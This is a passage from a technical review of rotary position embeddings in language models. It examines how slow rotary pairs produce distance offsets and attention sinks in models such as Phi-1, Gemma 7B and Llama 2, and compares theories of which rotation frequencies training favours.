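The location of the large values affects how well stored keys can be compressed. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and developers often compress them by quantisation, which represents each number with fewer bits. Two bits allow only four levels. If one coordinate of a key is 12 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, four evenly spaced levels from −1 to 12 are 4.3 apart, and every small coordinate rounds to −1. KIVI, a 2-bit compression method from 2024, avoids this by giving each key channel (the same coordinate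 across many tokens) its own scale. Jonasson notes that KIVI's developers found high-norm channels in the keys but not in the values. Separate scales work well if the large values stay in the same channels from token to token, which slow rotation helps them do. Llama 2's pair 53, near its band index, turns by less than 3 degrees over 100 tokens, so a long key vector with a stable direction keeps nearly the same two coordinates. In pair 0, which turns by 57 degrees per token, the same vector would swing between large positive and negative values in both channels. Jonasson warns that keys with such outliers may still need higher precision or more complex compression methods than other stored numbers.

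## What do these pairs do to attention over long distances?

Adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax, so a partial-cycle pair affects attention only when it adds different amounts to near and far tokens, or to ordinary tokens and a few unusual ones. Jonasson finds both effects. In his account, large partial-cycle pairs keep the scores of ordinary tokens low across the whole training window. The few tokens whose keys avoid this become attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention whatever their content.

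### Rotary offset features

Jonasson works with a head's mean query and mean key, so each rotary pair's contribution depends only on the distance p:

d(p) = |q||k| cos(φ − θp)

He calls the pair a rotary offset feature if d(p) stays below d(0) at every distance from 1 to L. The revised version of his paper is titled *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*.

Whether a pair qualifies depends only on the speed θ and the angle φ, because the lengths multiply both sides of the comparison. If φ, measured from 0 to 2π, is less than π, the angle shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows, so the cosine rises straight away and the pair doesn't qualify.

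If φ is greater than π, the angle shrinks towards π and the cosine falls, reaching −1 when the query and key point in opposite directions. The cosine then rises again. It regains its starting value at the angle 2π − φ, because cos(2π − φ) = cos φ. By that point the pair has turned by

φ − (2π − φ) = 2φ − 2π

A rotary offset feature must turn by less than this over the whole window:

Lθ < 2φ − 2π

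φ > π + Lθ/2

Only partial-cycle pairs can meet this bound, because φ can't exceed 2π. Jonasson prints a plus sign in the cosine, but with that sign the same steps would give the mirror image of his bound, φ < π − Lθ/2.

The definition covers two different cases. If φ is just under 2π, the query and key start almost aligned, and the pair's contribution starts high and falls with distance. A pair that starts exactly at the bound reaches full opposition halfway through the window and returns to its starting value at the end, so its contribution follows a U shape. For any pair that turns less than half a circle, the contribution is negative throughout.

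Jonasson doesn't mention that in the U-shaped case, where φ = π + Lθ/2, the contribution's maximum over the window is lower than for any other starting angle. A smaller angle raises the contribution at the far end of the window, and a larger one raises it at the near end. If training favours low scores for ordinary tokens at every distance, the angles should cluster around the bound instead of spreading out above it.

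### Do the large pairs meet the angle bound?

Jonasson tested the bound on the same outliers he had counted in partial-cycle pairs, which are keys with a radius above 6, 9 or 12. The table gives the share of outliers that exceed the angle bound. The figures in brackets are the shares after he lowered the bound by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

| Model | Average bound (radians) | Threshold 6 | Threshold 9 | Threshold 12 |
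|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 3.93 | 88% (94%) | 94% (98%) | 100% (100%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.19 | 72% (84%) | 79% (94%) | 79% (96%) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4.26 | 66% (84%) | 68% (94%) | 74% (97%) |

The bound allows about 35% of the possible angles in about 30% of the pairs, so it would capture roughly a tenth of the outliers by chance. Much of its success comes from the frequency condition alone, but the angle condition also contributes. At the middle threshold, all of DeepSeek's outliers are in partial-cycle pairs, and 68% of them exceed the angle bound, compared with about 32% if the angles were random.

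At the same threshold, 26% of DeepSeek's outliers lie within 0.1 radians below the bound, a strip that covers less than 2% of the circle. Jonasson's plots also show the large pairs clustering around the bound. This pattern is expected if the models keep ordinary tokens' scores low across the window, and it makes the strict definition look a little arbitrary. In Phi-1's pair 12, for example, an angle 0.1 radians too small means only that the contribution returns to its starting value 200 tokens before the end of the window.

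DeepSeek's percentages are weaker evidence than the number of outliers would suggest, because the angles of the 16 query heads that share a key are not independent.

### The U-shaped curve in a Phi-1 head

Jonasson examines one Phi-1 head that attends mostly to the current token and the two before it. Pair 12 has the largest radius of the head's 16 rotary pairs. It turns by 0.001 radians per token, or 2.05 radians over the 2,048-token window, so its angle bound is 4.17 radians.

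He splits the score between the mean query and mean key into each pair's contribution. The contributions of several faster pairs add up to a peak at distances 0 and 1, and their sum then drops quickly. Pair 12's contribution starts at about −35, falls further, and rises almost back to −35 by the end of the window.

The starting value roughly determines the depth of the U. If φ is exactly at the bound, a start of −35 implies that |q||k| is about 67, so the contribution reaches −67 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. Phi-1 divides its scores by 8, the square root of the head's dimension, so the scaled contribution falls by 4 from the start to the lowest point. All else being equal, a token 1,024 places back would get less than a fiftieth of the weight of one close by.

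Jonasson then subtracts pair 12 from the total. For distances up to about 50 tokens, the curve moves up and keeps nearly the same shape. By the estimate above, pair 12 changes by about 3 over those 50 tokens, or 0.35 after the division by 8. Over the three tokens that matter most to this head, it changes by only about 0.1 before the division.

The subtraction makes a large difference at longer distances, where the faster pairs sometimes come back into phase and their sum again gets close to its starting value. The head would attend to tokens at those distances if pair 12 did not make their scores too low to matter. Near the end of the window, pair 12 is almost back at its starting value and provides little relative suppression, but the faster pairs happen not to be in phase there.

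This decomposition explains how the pair could work, but Jonasson only removed a term from a calculated curve and did not switch off pair 12 in Phi-1 itself. The curve also uses mean vectors, whereas attention depends on individual queries and keys. According to *TriAttention*, the means predict a head's preferred distances when its queries and keys are tightly concentrated. Pair 12 in this head meets that condition apart from a few exceptional keys, so the curve probably describes fairly well how the head treats ordinary tokens. It would be less reliable for a head whose vectors vary more.

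Jonasson says this head is not unusual, and he finds similar angles in pair 12 across Phi-1's layers and heads wherever the radius is large. But he reports the subtraction for only one head. He also did not train models with different window lengths to test whether the angles change with L as the bound predicts.

### Stray attention from the faster pairs

The faster pairs do cause stray attention at long distances in at least one other model. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) averaged the attention of Qwen3-8B over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. One head in the first layer attends mainly to the previous token, but a considerable part of its attention leaks to tokens at many larger distances. They call these leaks "ghost" sub-diagonals because each distance forms a diagonal line in a plot of queries against keys. They trace the leaks to fast pairs, whose contributions swing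 rapidly between positive and negative.

They also prove that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many distances have scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The theorem applies to slow pairs too, but it puts no bound on how large these distances are. With a full set of pairs, they could be much longer than any text a model will ever read. Within a normal window, partial realignments of a few large pairs cause the trouble.

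WavePrune removes a pair's contribution to the attention score of any token farther away than the pair's period. Partial-cycle pairs have periods longer than the window, so they contribute at every distance within it. In Qwen3-8B, which has 64 rotary pairs and a base of 1,000,000, WavePrune removes the 24 fastest-rotating pairs for tokens more than 1,000 positions back, and the 35 fastest for tokens more than 10,000 back. In a 32,768-token text, only the 24 partial-cycle pairs contribute at distances beyond about 28,500 tokens.

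If the faster pairs carried useful information at such distances, removing them should reduce accuracy. Du and colleagues tested this on five models, without further training, using HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B improved from 35.7 to 40.0, and Ministral3-3B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-32B gained between 0.5 and 1.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.2 to 35.2. The models run with slowed rotations at these lengths, and the method uses the slowed periods.

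For most of these models, the slow pairs are enough to score the most distant tokens. The results also suggest that the slow pairs don't fully suppress stray peaks from the faster pairs, since otherwise removing those peaks wouldn't help. The Llama result is a reason not to generalise, because Llama's faster pairs may do something useful after their first turn.

Two further tests on Qwen3-8B with 32,000-token texts support this reading. In the first, Du and colleagues applied the cut-off only to the fastest pairs, then gradually included slower ones. Accuracy on tasks that require learning from examples in the text generally rose until they had included 40 pairs. Including more didn't help, as expected, because the remaining pairs have periods longer than the text. In the second test, they cut every pair off well before one full period, and accuracy fell sharply. This removes some partial-cycle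 pairs from distant scores, but it also removes faster pairs at shorter distances, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the slow pairs.

Heads that concentrate on a fixed distance rely much less on slow pairs. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied these heads in open models in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* and found that their queries and keys are nearly identical across tokens. Mean vectors should therefore describe these heads well. When they separated the contributions of 64 rotary pairs, those of the 42 fastest varied more with position than those of the 22 slowest, and they conclude that the fast and medium pairs matter more for this diagonal pattern. A head can have a clear diagonal pattern without a large offset feature like the one in Phi-1.

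### How a slow pair produces an attention sink

In the Phi-1 head, pair 12 also determines which tokens become sinks. Jonasson plots the pair's keys for a text of more than 800 tokens. Almost all of them point away from the mean query and have a negative dot product with it. Only the keys for the end-of-text marker at position 0 and the first line break, at position 204, have a positive one. Both tokens receive a large share of the head's attention from later tokens, which appears as two vertical stripes in the attention plot.

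Softmax weights must sum to 1, so when a head has nothing to retrieve, the sink receives the attention that would otherwise go to irrelevant tokens. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* describes weight shifting from the sink to a relevant token when the head finds one. For the current token to serve as the default instead, its query and key would have to align, which is difficult when a head's queries and keys form clusters that are far apart.

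An attention sink must receive high attention scores from queries at very different distances, so a slow pair suits it better than a fast pair, whose contribution to the score changes sign every few tokens.

*TriAttention* relates sinks to distance differently, describing some heads' score curves as peaking at large distances. A preference for distant tokens would favour the first token, which is always the furthest away. It would not distinguish a line break at position 204 from the tokens at 203 and 205, which are almost the same distance from every later query. The Phi-1 head distinguishes the line break by the direction of its key.

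### A worked example from Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues report scores for a sink in a different model, Gemma 7B. Their apostrophe head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that begins every text. The marker scores about 2, an apostrophe in the previous position scores about 7, and the other tokens score between 0 and −12.

Pair 118, which Barbero and colleagues number 119 because they count from 1, supplies most of this default preference for the first token. At distance zero, its usual query, (−4.1, 11.3), has these dot products with the usual key, (11.2, −3.5), and with the first token's key, (−2.5, 1.3):

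ordinary key: (−4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(−3.5) = −85.5

first token's key: (−4.1)(−2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) = 24.9

Gemma divides scores by 16, so these contributions become −5.3 for an ordinary token and 1.6 for the first token. The difference of 6.9 would give the first token about a thousand times the weight of an ordinary one. An apostrophe has an ordinary key in this pair, so the pair also contributes −5.3 to its score, and the other pairs must add about 12 to bring the score up to 7. Barbero and colleagues attribute this increase to the fastest pairs, which can identify the previous position.

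The query points at 110 degrees and the ordinary key at −17 degrees. The counterclockwise angle from query to key is therefore 233 degrees, or 4.06 radians. To compare this with Jonasson's bound, the pair's frequency is 10,000^(−236/256) = 0.000205, so it turns by 1.68 radians over Gemma's 8,192-token window:

π + 1.68/2 = 3.98 radians

The pair meets the criterion for a rotary offset feature by only 0.08 radians. As with many of Jonasson's outliers, its angle is therefore close to the one that keeps the attention scores of ordinary tokens lowest across the window.

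Barbero and colleagues expect the mechanism to be stable within Gemma's window and to break over long enough texts, but they don't calculate at what length. Putting their vectors into |q||k|cos(φ − θp) gives an estimate. The following values come from this calculation for one pair, before the division by 16, and are not measurements of the running model.

| Distance p | Ordinary key | First token's key |
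|---|---|---|
| 0 | −85.5 | 24.9 |
| 2,000 | −123.2 | 32.0 |
| 4,096 | −140.6 | 33.7 |
| 8,192 | −102.0 | 20.0 |
| 12,000 | −3.7 | −5.1 |
| 13,000 | 25.1 | −11.8 |

The first token keeps a large advantage throughout the 8,192-token window. Its key starts 43 degrees ahead of the query, so the rotation at first brings the two closer together, and its contribution peaks at a distance of about 3,600 tokens. An ordinary token's key points directly opposite the query at about 4,500 tokens. Beyond a distance of just under 12,000 tokens, this pair contributes more for ordinary tokens near the start of the text than for the first token. Its contribution for ordinary tokens close to the query remains at about −85, which is still lower than for the first token.

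How long the first token keeps its advantage depends heavily on the direction of rotation. If the pair turned the other way, with the same vectors, the first token would lose its advantage at about 3,300 tokens, less than halfway through the window. That suggests the model learned angles suited to both the rotation and the training length, though this is only one head and the result could be luck.

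Among ordinary tokens, the pair reduces attention most in the middle of the window, instead of reducing it steadily with distance. Compared with a token right next to the query, it reduces the weight of a token 4,500 places back to about 3%, but that of a token 8,192 places back only to 36%.

An advantage over each other token also doesn't guarantee the first token most of the attention, because the number of other tokens grows with the text. If all the other pairs contributed equally to every token, pair 118 would give the first token about 92% of the attention from a query at position 100, 70% at position 1,000, and 38% at position 8,192. The first token would still be a strong sink at position 8,192, where an equal split among all tokens would give it about 0.01%. But for the head to attend only to the first token in a long text, other pairs or other layers would have to contribute.

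### Is alignment necessary?

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* traces attention sinks to the first token's key, which it finds is unusually short. The key's dot product with any query is therefore close to zero. When the average query-key product is negative, a product near zero is enough for the first token to receive more attention than other tokens, even if its key does not point towards the query.

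Gemma's numbers fit both explanations. At distance zero, the first token's advantage in pair 118 is 110, of which 85 comes from the negative contribution of the ordinary keys and only 25 from the alignment of the first token's key. A key of length zero would keep about three quarters of the advantage and be unaffected by rotation. In Phi-1, too, the two sink keys lie just above the origin. In both heads, the essential part seems to be that the slow pair lowers the attention scores of all the other tokens.

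*What are you sinking?* (2025) also describes a short first key that aligns well with the queries, but it attributes the sink partly to the first position itself. RoPE leaves the vectors at that position unrotated, which the paper describes as a computational advantage. This part of the argument is hard to accept because RoPE scores depend only on the distance between tokens, not on which position is unrotated.

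### Where does the first token's special key come from?

A slow pair can favour a token only if that token already has an unusual key. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) investigate what makes the first token unusual. They measure the share of a model's heads in which a token receives, on average, more than 30% of the attention from the tokens that can attend to it. The first position is often occupied by a special marker, so they remove the marker in the two experiments below to separate its effect from that of the position.

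One experiment rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position in the 64-token text. The other forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, as the causal mask does to the first token.

| Model | First token, normal | First token, key moved | Token 16, normal | Token 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 93% | 1% | 84% |
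| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 91% | 0% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |

Moving the key barely weakened the sinks, so Kiya and colleagues conclude that the first token's rotation has little effect on them. The result counts against any explanation that depends on fast pairs or on the first position being unrotated. But it provides almost no evidence about slow pairs, because a key that moves by at most 63 positions turns by less than 5 degrees in any of Llama 2's partial-cycle pairs. A sink that depends on those pairs should therefore survive the test. A fairer test would move the key by thousands of positions in a long text.

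Forcing token 16 to attend only to itself created sinks in all five models, although the effect in Mistral was weak. Doing so in layers 1 to 3 alone produced at least 90% of the full effect. Kiya and colleagues' explanation is that a token's attention output normally mixes the values of several tokens, while the first token's output can contain only its own value. They link this unmixed output to a few extremely large numbers in the token's internal representation, which often accompany sinks.

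A test of this explanation used text that repeated a single token, so mixing the values changed nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, the extremely large numbers then appeared at every position. When one different token was inserted, they appeared only at positions before the values began to mix. Llama 2 and Qwen2 gave similar results, but in Mistral and Pythia the effect was weaker and depended more on the choice of tokens.

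These findings are compatible with Jonasson's. The causal mask could make the first token distinctive in the early layers, and later heads could then turn that difference into a key that avoids the negative contribution of a slow pair. Neither study tests this connection. One test would be to force token 16 to attend only to itself and check whether its key shrinks or turns towards the query in the partial-cycle pairs.

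The mask can't be the whole explanation, since it doesn't account for Phi-1's line break at position 204, which can attend to all the tokens before it. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a text have the same cause. They also found that the beginning-of-text marker attracts attention wherever it is placed. When they swapped the marker with the token at position 16, the marker became a sink there in 76% of Llama 2's heads, 43% of Llama 3.2's and 64% of Mistral's. So a token's identity can be enough to give it a special key.

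Sinks also form in models without rotary embeddings, such as GPT-2, which adds position information to the token vectors, so slow rotation is not necessary for a sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sinks to a learned bias in the queries, the first layer's processing of the position encoding, and the structure of the key projection. Interfering with any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink, and the paper concludes that no single mechanism is responsible for sinks in all models. In models that use RoPE, a large slow pair is one way for a head to single out a sink across thousands of tokens.

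Slower rotation doesn't always produce more sinks. Earlier work suggested that lower rotation frequencies weaken the first token's advantage and let more sinks form elsewhere in the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) compared 11 model families with bases from 10,000 to 500,000. Several, including CodeLlama, had very large bases but none of the secondary sinks the paper describes.

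## Why does training put magnitude in these pairs?

Softmax is part of the reason. If a head's queries and keys in one rotary pair are the same for every token, the pair adds A·cos(θp) + B·sin(θp) to the score at distance p, where A and B don't depend on p. Training changes A in proportion to the sum of g_p·cos(θp) over all distances, where g_p is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score at distance p.

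Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so for any one query the values g_p sum to zero. If cos(θp) hardly changes across the window, the sum of g_p cos(θp) is also close to zero, and there is little training pressure to lengthen the vectors. This applies only to the part of the queries and keys that all tokens share. When keys differ with content, a pair can give tokens different scores even without rotating.

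Two theories from 2026 assume that a useful pair must vary with distance. One derives the best frequency from the window length, and the other derives it from the distances between related tokens in the data.

### The frequency that varies most over the window

Oka and colleagues ask which frequency allows the largest variation with position when the vectors have a fixed length. In their simpler version, they calculate the variance of cos(θm) for positions m spread evenly from 0 to L. The result depends only on x = θL, the angle that the pair covers in the window:

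mean of cos(θm) = sin(x)/x

mean of cos²(θm) = 1/2 + sin(2x)/(4x)

V(x) = 1/2 + sin(2x)/(4x) − (sin(x)/x)²

The variance V is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Its derivative is zero where

2x²cos(2x) − 5x·sin(2x) + 8sin²(x) = 0

and the solution with the largest variance is x ≈ 3.657 radians, or 0.58 of a turn. Setting b^(−2i/d) equal to 3.657/L gives the predicted pair:

i* = (d/2)·log_b(L/3.657)

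This is the formula for the critical index with 3.657 in place of 2π. In a head with 64 pairs, the predicted pair is about four places above the critical index at a base of 10,000, and between two and three places above it at a base of 1,000,000.

V rises steeply on the slow side of the maximum but is almost flat on the fast side. It is 0.09 for a pair that makes a quarter turn, 0.50 for half a turn and 0.54 at the maximum. Every full-cycle pair has a variance between about 0.46 and 0.53. The calculation therefore gives a good reason to avoid the slowest pairs but almost none to avoid the fast ones. (Oka and colleagues describe V as having a single peak. It has a series of them, but the one at 3.657 is the highest.)

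The cosine alone describes a pair whose query and key start out aligned or opposed. In an appendix, Oka and colleagues allow any mixture of cosine and sine with a fixed overall size. The mixture with the largest variance is a sine wave centred on the middle of the window, and its variance is

1/2 − sin(x)/(2x)

This peaks at 0.61 when x ≈ 4.493, or 0.72 of a turn. The peak is clearer than in the simpler version, and the predicted pair is one or two places closer to the high-frequency end.

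Both versions treat all distances as equally common, which is true only for the last token in the window. Weighting each distance by how often it occurs in a full window moves the optimum of the simpler version to about 4.9 radians.

### The frequency that matches the data

In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu and colleagues argue that the window length matters only indirectly. They describe a dataset by a function K(r), which measures how much a prediction depends on information r tokens back. The dependency width W is the largest distance at which K is above zero.

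They measure how well a pair separates distance r from distance zero by its positional contrast, 1 − cos(θr). The contrast grows until the pair has made half a turn and then shrinks, so beyond that point two different distances give the same value. A frequency is admissible only if it stays within half a turn over the whole dependency width, which means θW ≤ π. Among the admissible frequencies, the best one has the highest average contrast:

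U(θ) = average of 1 − cos(θr), weighted by K(r)

The derivative of U is the weighted average of r·sin(θr). As long as θ is below π/W, the angle θr lies between 0 and π at every relevant distance, so the sine is positive and U increases with θ. The best admissible frequency is therefore the fastest one:

θ* = π/W

The proof works for any shape of K, but the constant π comes from the half-turn condition, not the contrast. If every distance up to L matters equally, U equals 1 − sin(x)/x, which is twice the variance in Oka and colleagues' general version, so without the half-turn condition U would peak at the same 4.493 radians. The theories therefore disagree only on whether a useful pair can pass half a turn and whether L or W sets the scale.

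Wu and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial sequences of 4,096 numbers, divided into blocks of 32 to 2,048. Each block had a hidden value of +1 or −1, and each number in the block was that value plus Gaussian noise. Numbers in different blocks were unrelated, so the dependency width was the block length B.

A two-layer attention-only network, with one head per layer, had to reproduce the number 16 places back. For each block length B, Wu and colleagues calculated an effective frequency, the energy-weighted geometric mean of the second layer's frequencies. It fell as B grew, and a fit of the form c/B gave c = 3.02, 4% below π. Without the half-turn condition, the contrast for this type of data would peak at 2π/B, so the result supports the condition.

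The close match with π may be partly luck. An average over all pairs need not equal the frequency of the strongest pair, and training lasted only 200 steps. The number the network must reproduce is always 16 places back, whatever the block length. Under the theory, a network that had learned to copy it would have a dependency width of 16 in every case. The network was probably estimating the hidden value from nearby numbers in the same block instead. The experiment shows that data alone can shift the frequencies a model uses, but it doesn't measure the constant precisely.

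A test with text gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained 12-layer models on synthetic school mathematics problems that needed 2, 5 or 10 operations. Problems with more operations put related words further apart, and the models trained on them relied on slower pairs across their layers. All three models had a base of 100,000 and a window of 2,048 tokens, so Oka and colleagues' formula predicts no difference between them.

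### Predictions for released models

The table compares the variance formula's predictions, using 3.657, with the bands observed in released models. The observed values are Oka and colleagues' band indices, except for Phi-1, where the value is the pair in which Jonasson found large vectors. The fifth column is the band's rotation frequency divided by the predicted frequency. The last column is the dependency width that would make the band's frequency optimal under Wu and colleagues' theorem.

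| Model | Predicted pair | Observed | Observed ÷ predicted | Relative speed | Matching width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 11.0 | 12 | 1.09 | 0.56 | 1.5 L |
| Gemma 7B | 107.2 | 116.7 | 1.09 | 0.51 | 1.7 L |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.8 | 53.5 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 1.7 L |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.6 | 43.4 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 2.8 L |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.2 | 51.0 | 1.18 | 0.18 | 4.7 L |
| Phi-3-small | 35.7 | 36.7 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.1 L |

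Oka and colleagues report that, across their five models, the band lies at about 1.1 times the predicted index. Rotation speed falls exponentially with the pair index, so a small difference in index can be a large difference in speed. The bands rotate at between 18% and 82% of the predicted speed. Using the more general constant, 4.493, widens the gap between predicted and observed speeds.

Qwen3 has the largest gap between the predicted and observed pairs, but its band may have formed under earlier training settings. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* notes that Qwen3's last pretraining stage raised the sequence length from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. With 4,096-token texts and a base of 10,000, the predicted pair would be 48.8, much closer to the observed 51.0. The same paper finds several bands in Qwen3-4B, at positions that change with depth, so a single average may not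 describe such a model well.

Wu and colleagues do not predict a single frequency for ordinary language, which has dependencies at many scales, but their theorem does imply a lower limit. A model can't learn dependencies longer than its training window, so W is at most L, and the best frequency should make at least half a turn within the window. Every band in the table makes less than half a turn. Averaging over heads can't explain this, because it makes the bands look faster than they are. Something else must favour slower pairs than either theory predicts.

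### Oka and colleagues' small models

Released models differ in many ways besides base and length, so to isolate these two settings, Oka and colleagues trained 12 versions of their 16-layer Wikipedia model, which has 8 heads per layer and 64 rotary pairs per head. The predictions below again use 3.657, and the last column gives the number of turns a pair at the band index makes within the training window.

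| L | Base | Predicted pair | Band index | Turns at band index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 0.22 |
| 512 | 10,000 | 34.3 | 30.1 | 1.1 |
| 512 | 500,000 | 24.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| 512 | 1,000,000 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 0.24 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 0.21 |
| 1,024 | 500,000 | 27.5 | 18.3 | 3.9 |
| 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 26.1 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 53.1 | 60.5 | 0.24 |
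| 2,048 | 10,000 | 44.0 | 52.1 | 0.18 |
| 2,048 | 500,000 | 30.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 |
| 2,048 | 1,000,000 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 26.5 |

With a base of 10,000 and the two longer windows, the band index is about 1.18 times the prediction, close to the ratio in the released models. At the two largest bases, the formula fails badly. For L = 2,048 and a base of 500,000, it predicts pair 31, but the reported average is 16.6, where a pair turns about 11 times within the window. The formula also predicts that the band moves up about three places with each doubling of L at these bases, but the reported index changes little or falls.

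Oka and colleagues check the formula on the small models only where the base equals L. They report a prediction of 59 for all three such models, close to the observed value of about 60, but their formula gives between 51 and 53. These models are also an easy test because their slowest pair makes nearly a fifth of a turn, so almost any theory that favours slow pairs would put the band near the end of the range.

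### Does averaging over heads explain the gap?

The band index averages the dominant pairs of all 128 heads in each small model. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* found that heads that attend to a fixed distance rely mainly on fast pairs. These heads could therefore lower the average.

Suppose that in the model with L = 2,048 and a base of 500,000, the band is at pair 31 and pair 0 dominates in all the other heads. For the average to be 16.6, 46% of the heads would then have to be of the fast kind. With a base of 1,000,000, 60% would have to be. But with a base of 10,000, where the average is 52.1, at most 17% of the heads can be fast, even if all the others have their longest keys in pair 63.

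Averaging can therefore explain the gap only if a larger base makes a fast pair dominant in many more heads. This is possible because a large base creates many slow pairs that hardly rotate and are nearly interchangeable. A head could spread its content information over them, leaving a fast pair with the longest key. A histogram of the dominant pairs would settle this, but Oka and colleagues report only the averages.

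Their plots of single heads offer some support. In heads that match content, they describe the bands as being in nearly the same place at bases of 500,000 and 1,000,000. The formula predicts a difference of one or two places, but the average index for L = 2,048 drops by five.

*Two Principles* provides stronger support. It tests the same two bases, 10,000 and 1,000,000, in models with 380 million parameters and 32 rotary pairs per head. It removes one pair's contribution from a head's scores, recomputes the softmax and measures how much the attention weights change, rather than using vector lengths. Another measure keeps the contribution but stops the pair's rotation.

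| L | Base | Predicted with 3.657 | Predicted with 4.493 | Observed band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 10,000 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 21–22 |
| 2,048 | 1,000,000 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 14–15 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 24.4 | 23.7 | about 24 |

The formula works here at a base of 1,000,000, where Oka and colleagues' average is far off. The pairs are too widely spaced in speed for the results to show which constant is better. Neighbouring pairs differ by a third at a base of 10,000 and by half at 1,000,000.

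The measurements on these models fit the variance theory's assumption that all distances are about equally common, because they use only the last 128 positions in the window as queries. The models also use QK-norm, which normalises the lengths of queries and keys. Without it, the bands moved to about pair 23 at the smaller base and to pairs 15–16 at the larger one. This shift is in the same direction as the gap in the released models, so limits on vector length may affect where the band forms.

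### What speed does training choose?

In ordinary RoPE, training can change a pair's vectors but not its rotation frequency. The models in *LeRoPE* learn both, with one frequency per pair shared across all layers and heads. The frequencies start at their usual values for a base of 10,000.

The paper derives how the loss changes with a pair's rotation speed. Each query and key contribute the product of the distance between them, their lengths in that pair, the sine of the angle between them after rotation, and the effect of their score on the loss. The distance factor gives faraway tokens more influence because the same change in speed turns them by a larger angle. The paper's plot of these contributions by distance shows that they largely cancel, so whether a speed rises or falls depends on a small remainder.

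Even so, in each of six runs, with models of 217 million to 2.5 billion parameters and windows of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, a single pair came to supply most of the distance-dependent part of the score. Its total rotation over the window, θL, was between 2.7 and 3.1 radians. The average was 2.94, which is nearer to π than to 3.66 or 4.49. Slower pairs moved towards zero rotation.

The data also had some effect. In a model trained on Python code with a 2,048-token window, the dominant pair had a period of 5,250 tokens, which gives θL = 2.45. With an 8,192-token window, θL was 3.10. The difference could reflect different dependency widths, but each value comes from a single run.

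In the six runs on ordinary text, the dominant pair began at between 2.4 and 5.5 turns per window and slowed to about half a turn. In comparable models with fixed frequencies, no single pair dominated, and several pairs shared the distance-dependent part of the score, each contributing far less. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which speed is useful than about how ordinary RoPE models distribute their magnitudes.

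### A distance offset or a position-free channel?

The learned pair's contribution is close to zero at short distances, strongly negative in the middle of the window and about zero again at the end. This is the U shape of a rotary offset feature. A U-shaped contribution can stay at or below zero throughout the window only if the pair makes no more than half a turn, so the offset explanation also leads to a value of π.

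The learned pair contributes about the same to the nearest and the farthest tokens. This shape fits poorly with Wu and colleagues' reason for the half-turn limit, which is to keep every distance distinguishable from the others.

Starting angles are also evidence against the variance theory. Variance is largest when the contribution is high in one half of the window and low in the other, which happens when φ = θL/2 ± π/2. An offset feature at Jonasson's bound has φ = π + θL/2, so its contribution is symmetrical about the middle of the window. In Phi-1's pair 12, an angle at the bound gives a variance of 0.021, only 7% of the maximum of 0.283 for that frequency. The Gemma head that attends to apostrophes reaches between 5% and 6% of the maximum in pair 118.

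Jonasson found that large slow pairs cluster around the bound, so these two examples are probably not exceptional. At least in the models he studied, training does not seem to have produced angles that make scores vary as much as possible with distance.

Another explanation, from Barbero and colleagues, is that slow pairs serve as nearly position-free channels for content. This would explain why the observed bands are slower than both theories predict. But if freedom from position were all that mattered, the slowest pairs should be the largest, and in models with large bases they usually aren't. Phi-1 is stronger evidence that something else matters too, because some of its largest keys are in partial-cycle pairs even though it has unrotated dimensions.

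Wu and colleagues object that a slow pair still changes the score with distance, only more gradually. They also point out that changing the training length moves the band, which we would not expect if the division between position and content were fixed. But the training length also determines which pairs are nearly position-free, which weakens the second objection.

The explanations can each be right about different pairs. *Two Principles* finds that heads which retrieve content often rely on pairs slower than the band, where stopping the rotation has little effect. *LeRoPE* ends up with a similar division, in which one pair makes about half a turn and many others barely move. If ordinary models need both kinds of pair, an average based on the longest keys would fall between them. That could explain why the band indices of released models correspond to slower pairs than predicted, but nobody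 has tested this.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The test that takes the least compute would be to measure φ for the largest slow pairs in existing models with different training lengths and compare it with the angles that the variance and offset explanations predict. Jonasson's data cover three models, and their angles fit the offset explanation better.

One could separate the effects of window length and dependency width by training two models on the same documents with the same window, but shuffling the paragraphs for one of them. Shuffling weakens long-range dependencies without removing any distances. The variance formula predicts that the band stays where it is, while Wu and colleagues' theorem predicts that it moves to faster pairs.

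Adding unrotated dimensions to an otherwise identical model would test the position-free explanation. Most of the band's magnitude should move to the new dimensions if the band only carries content, but stay where it is if the band provides a distance offset. Giving each head a built-in option to attend to nothing would test part of the offset explanation, because the head would no longer need slow pairs to create an attention sink.

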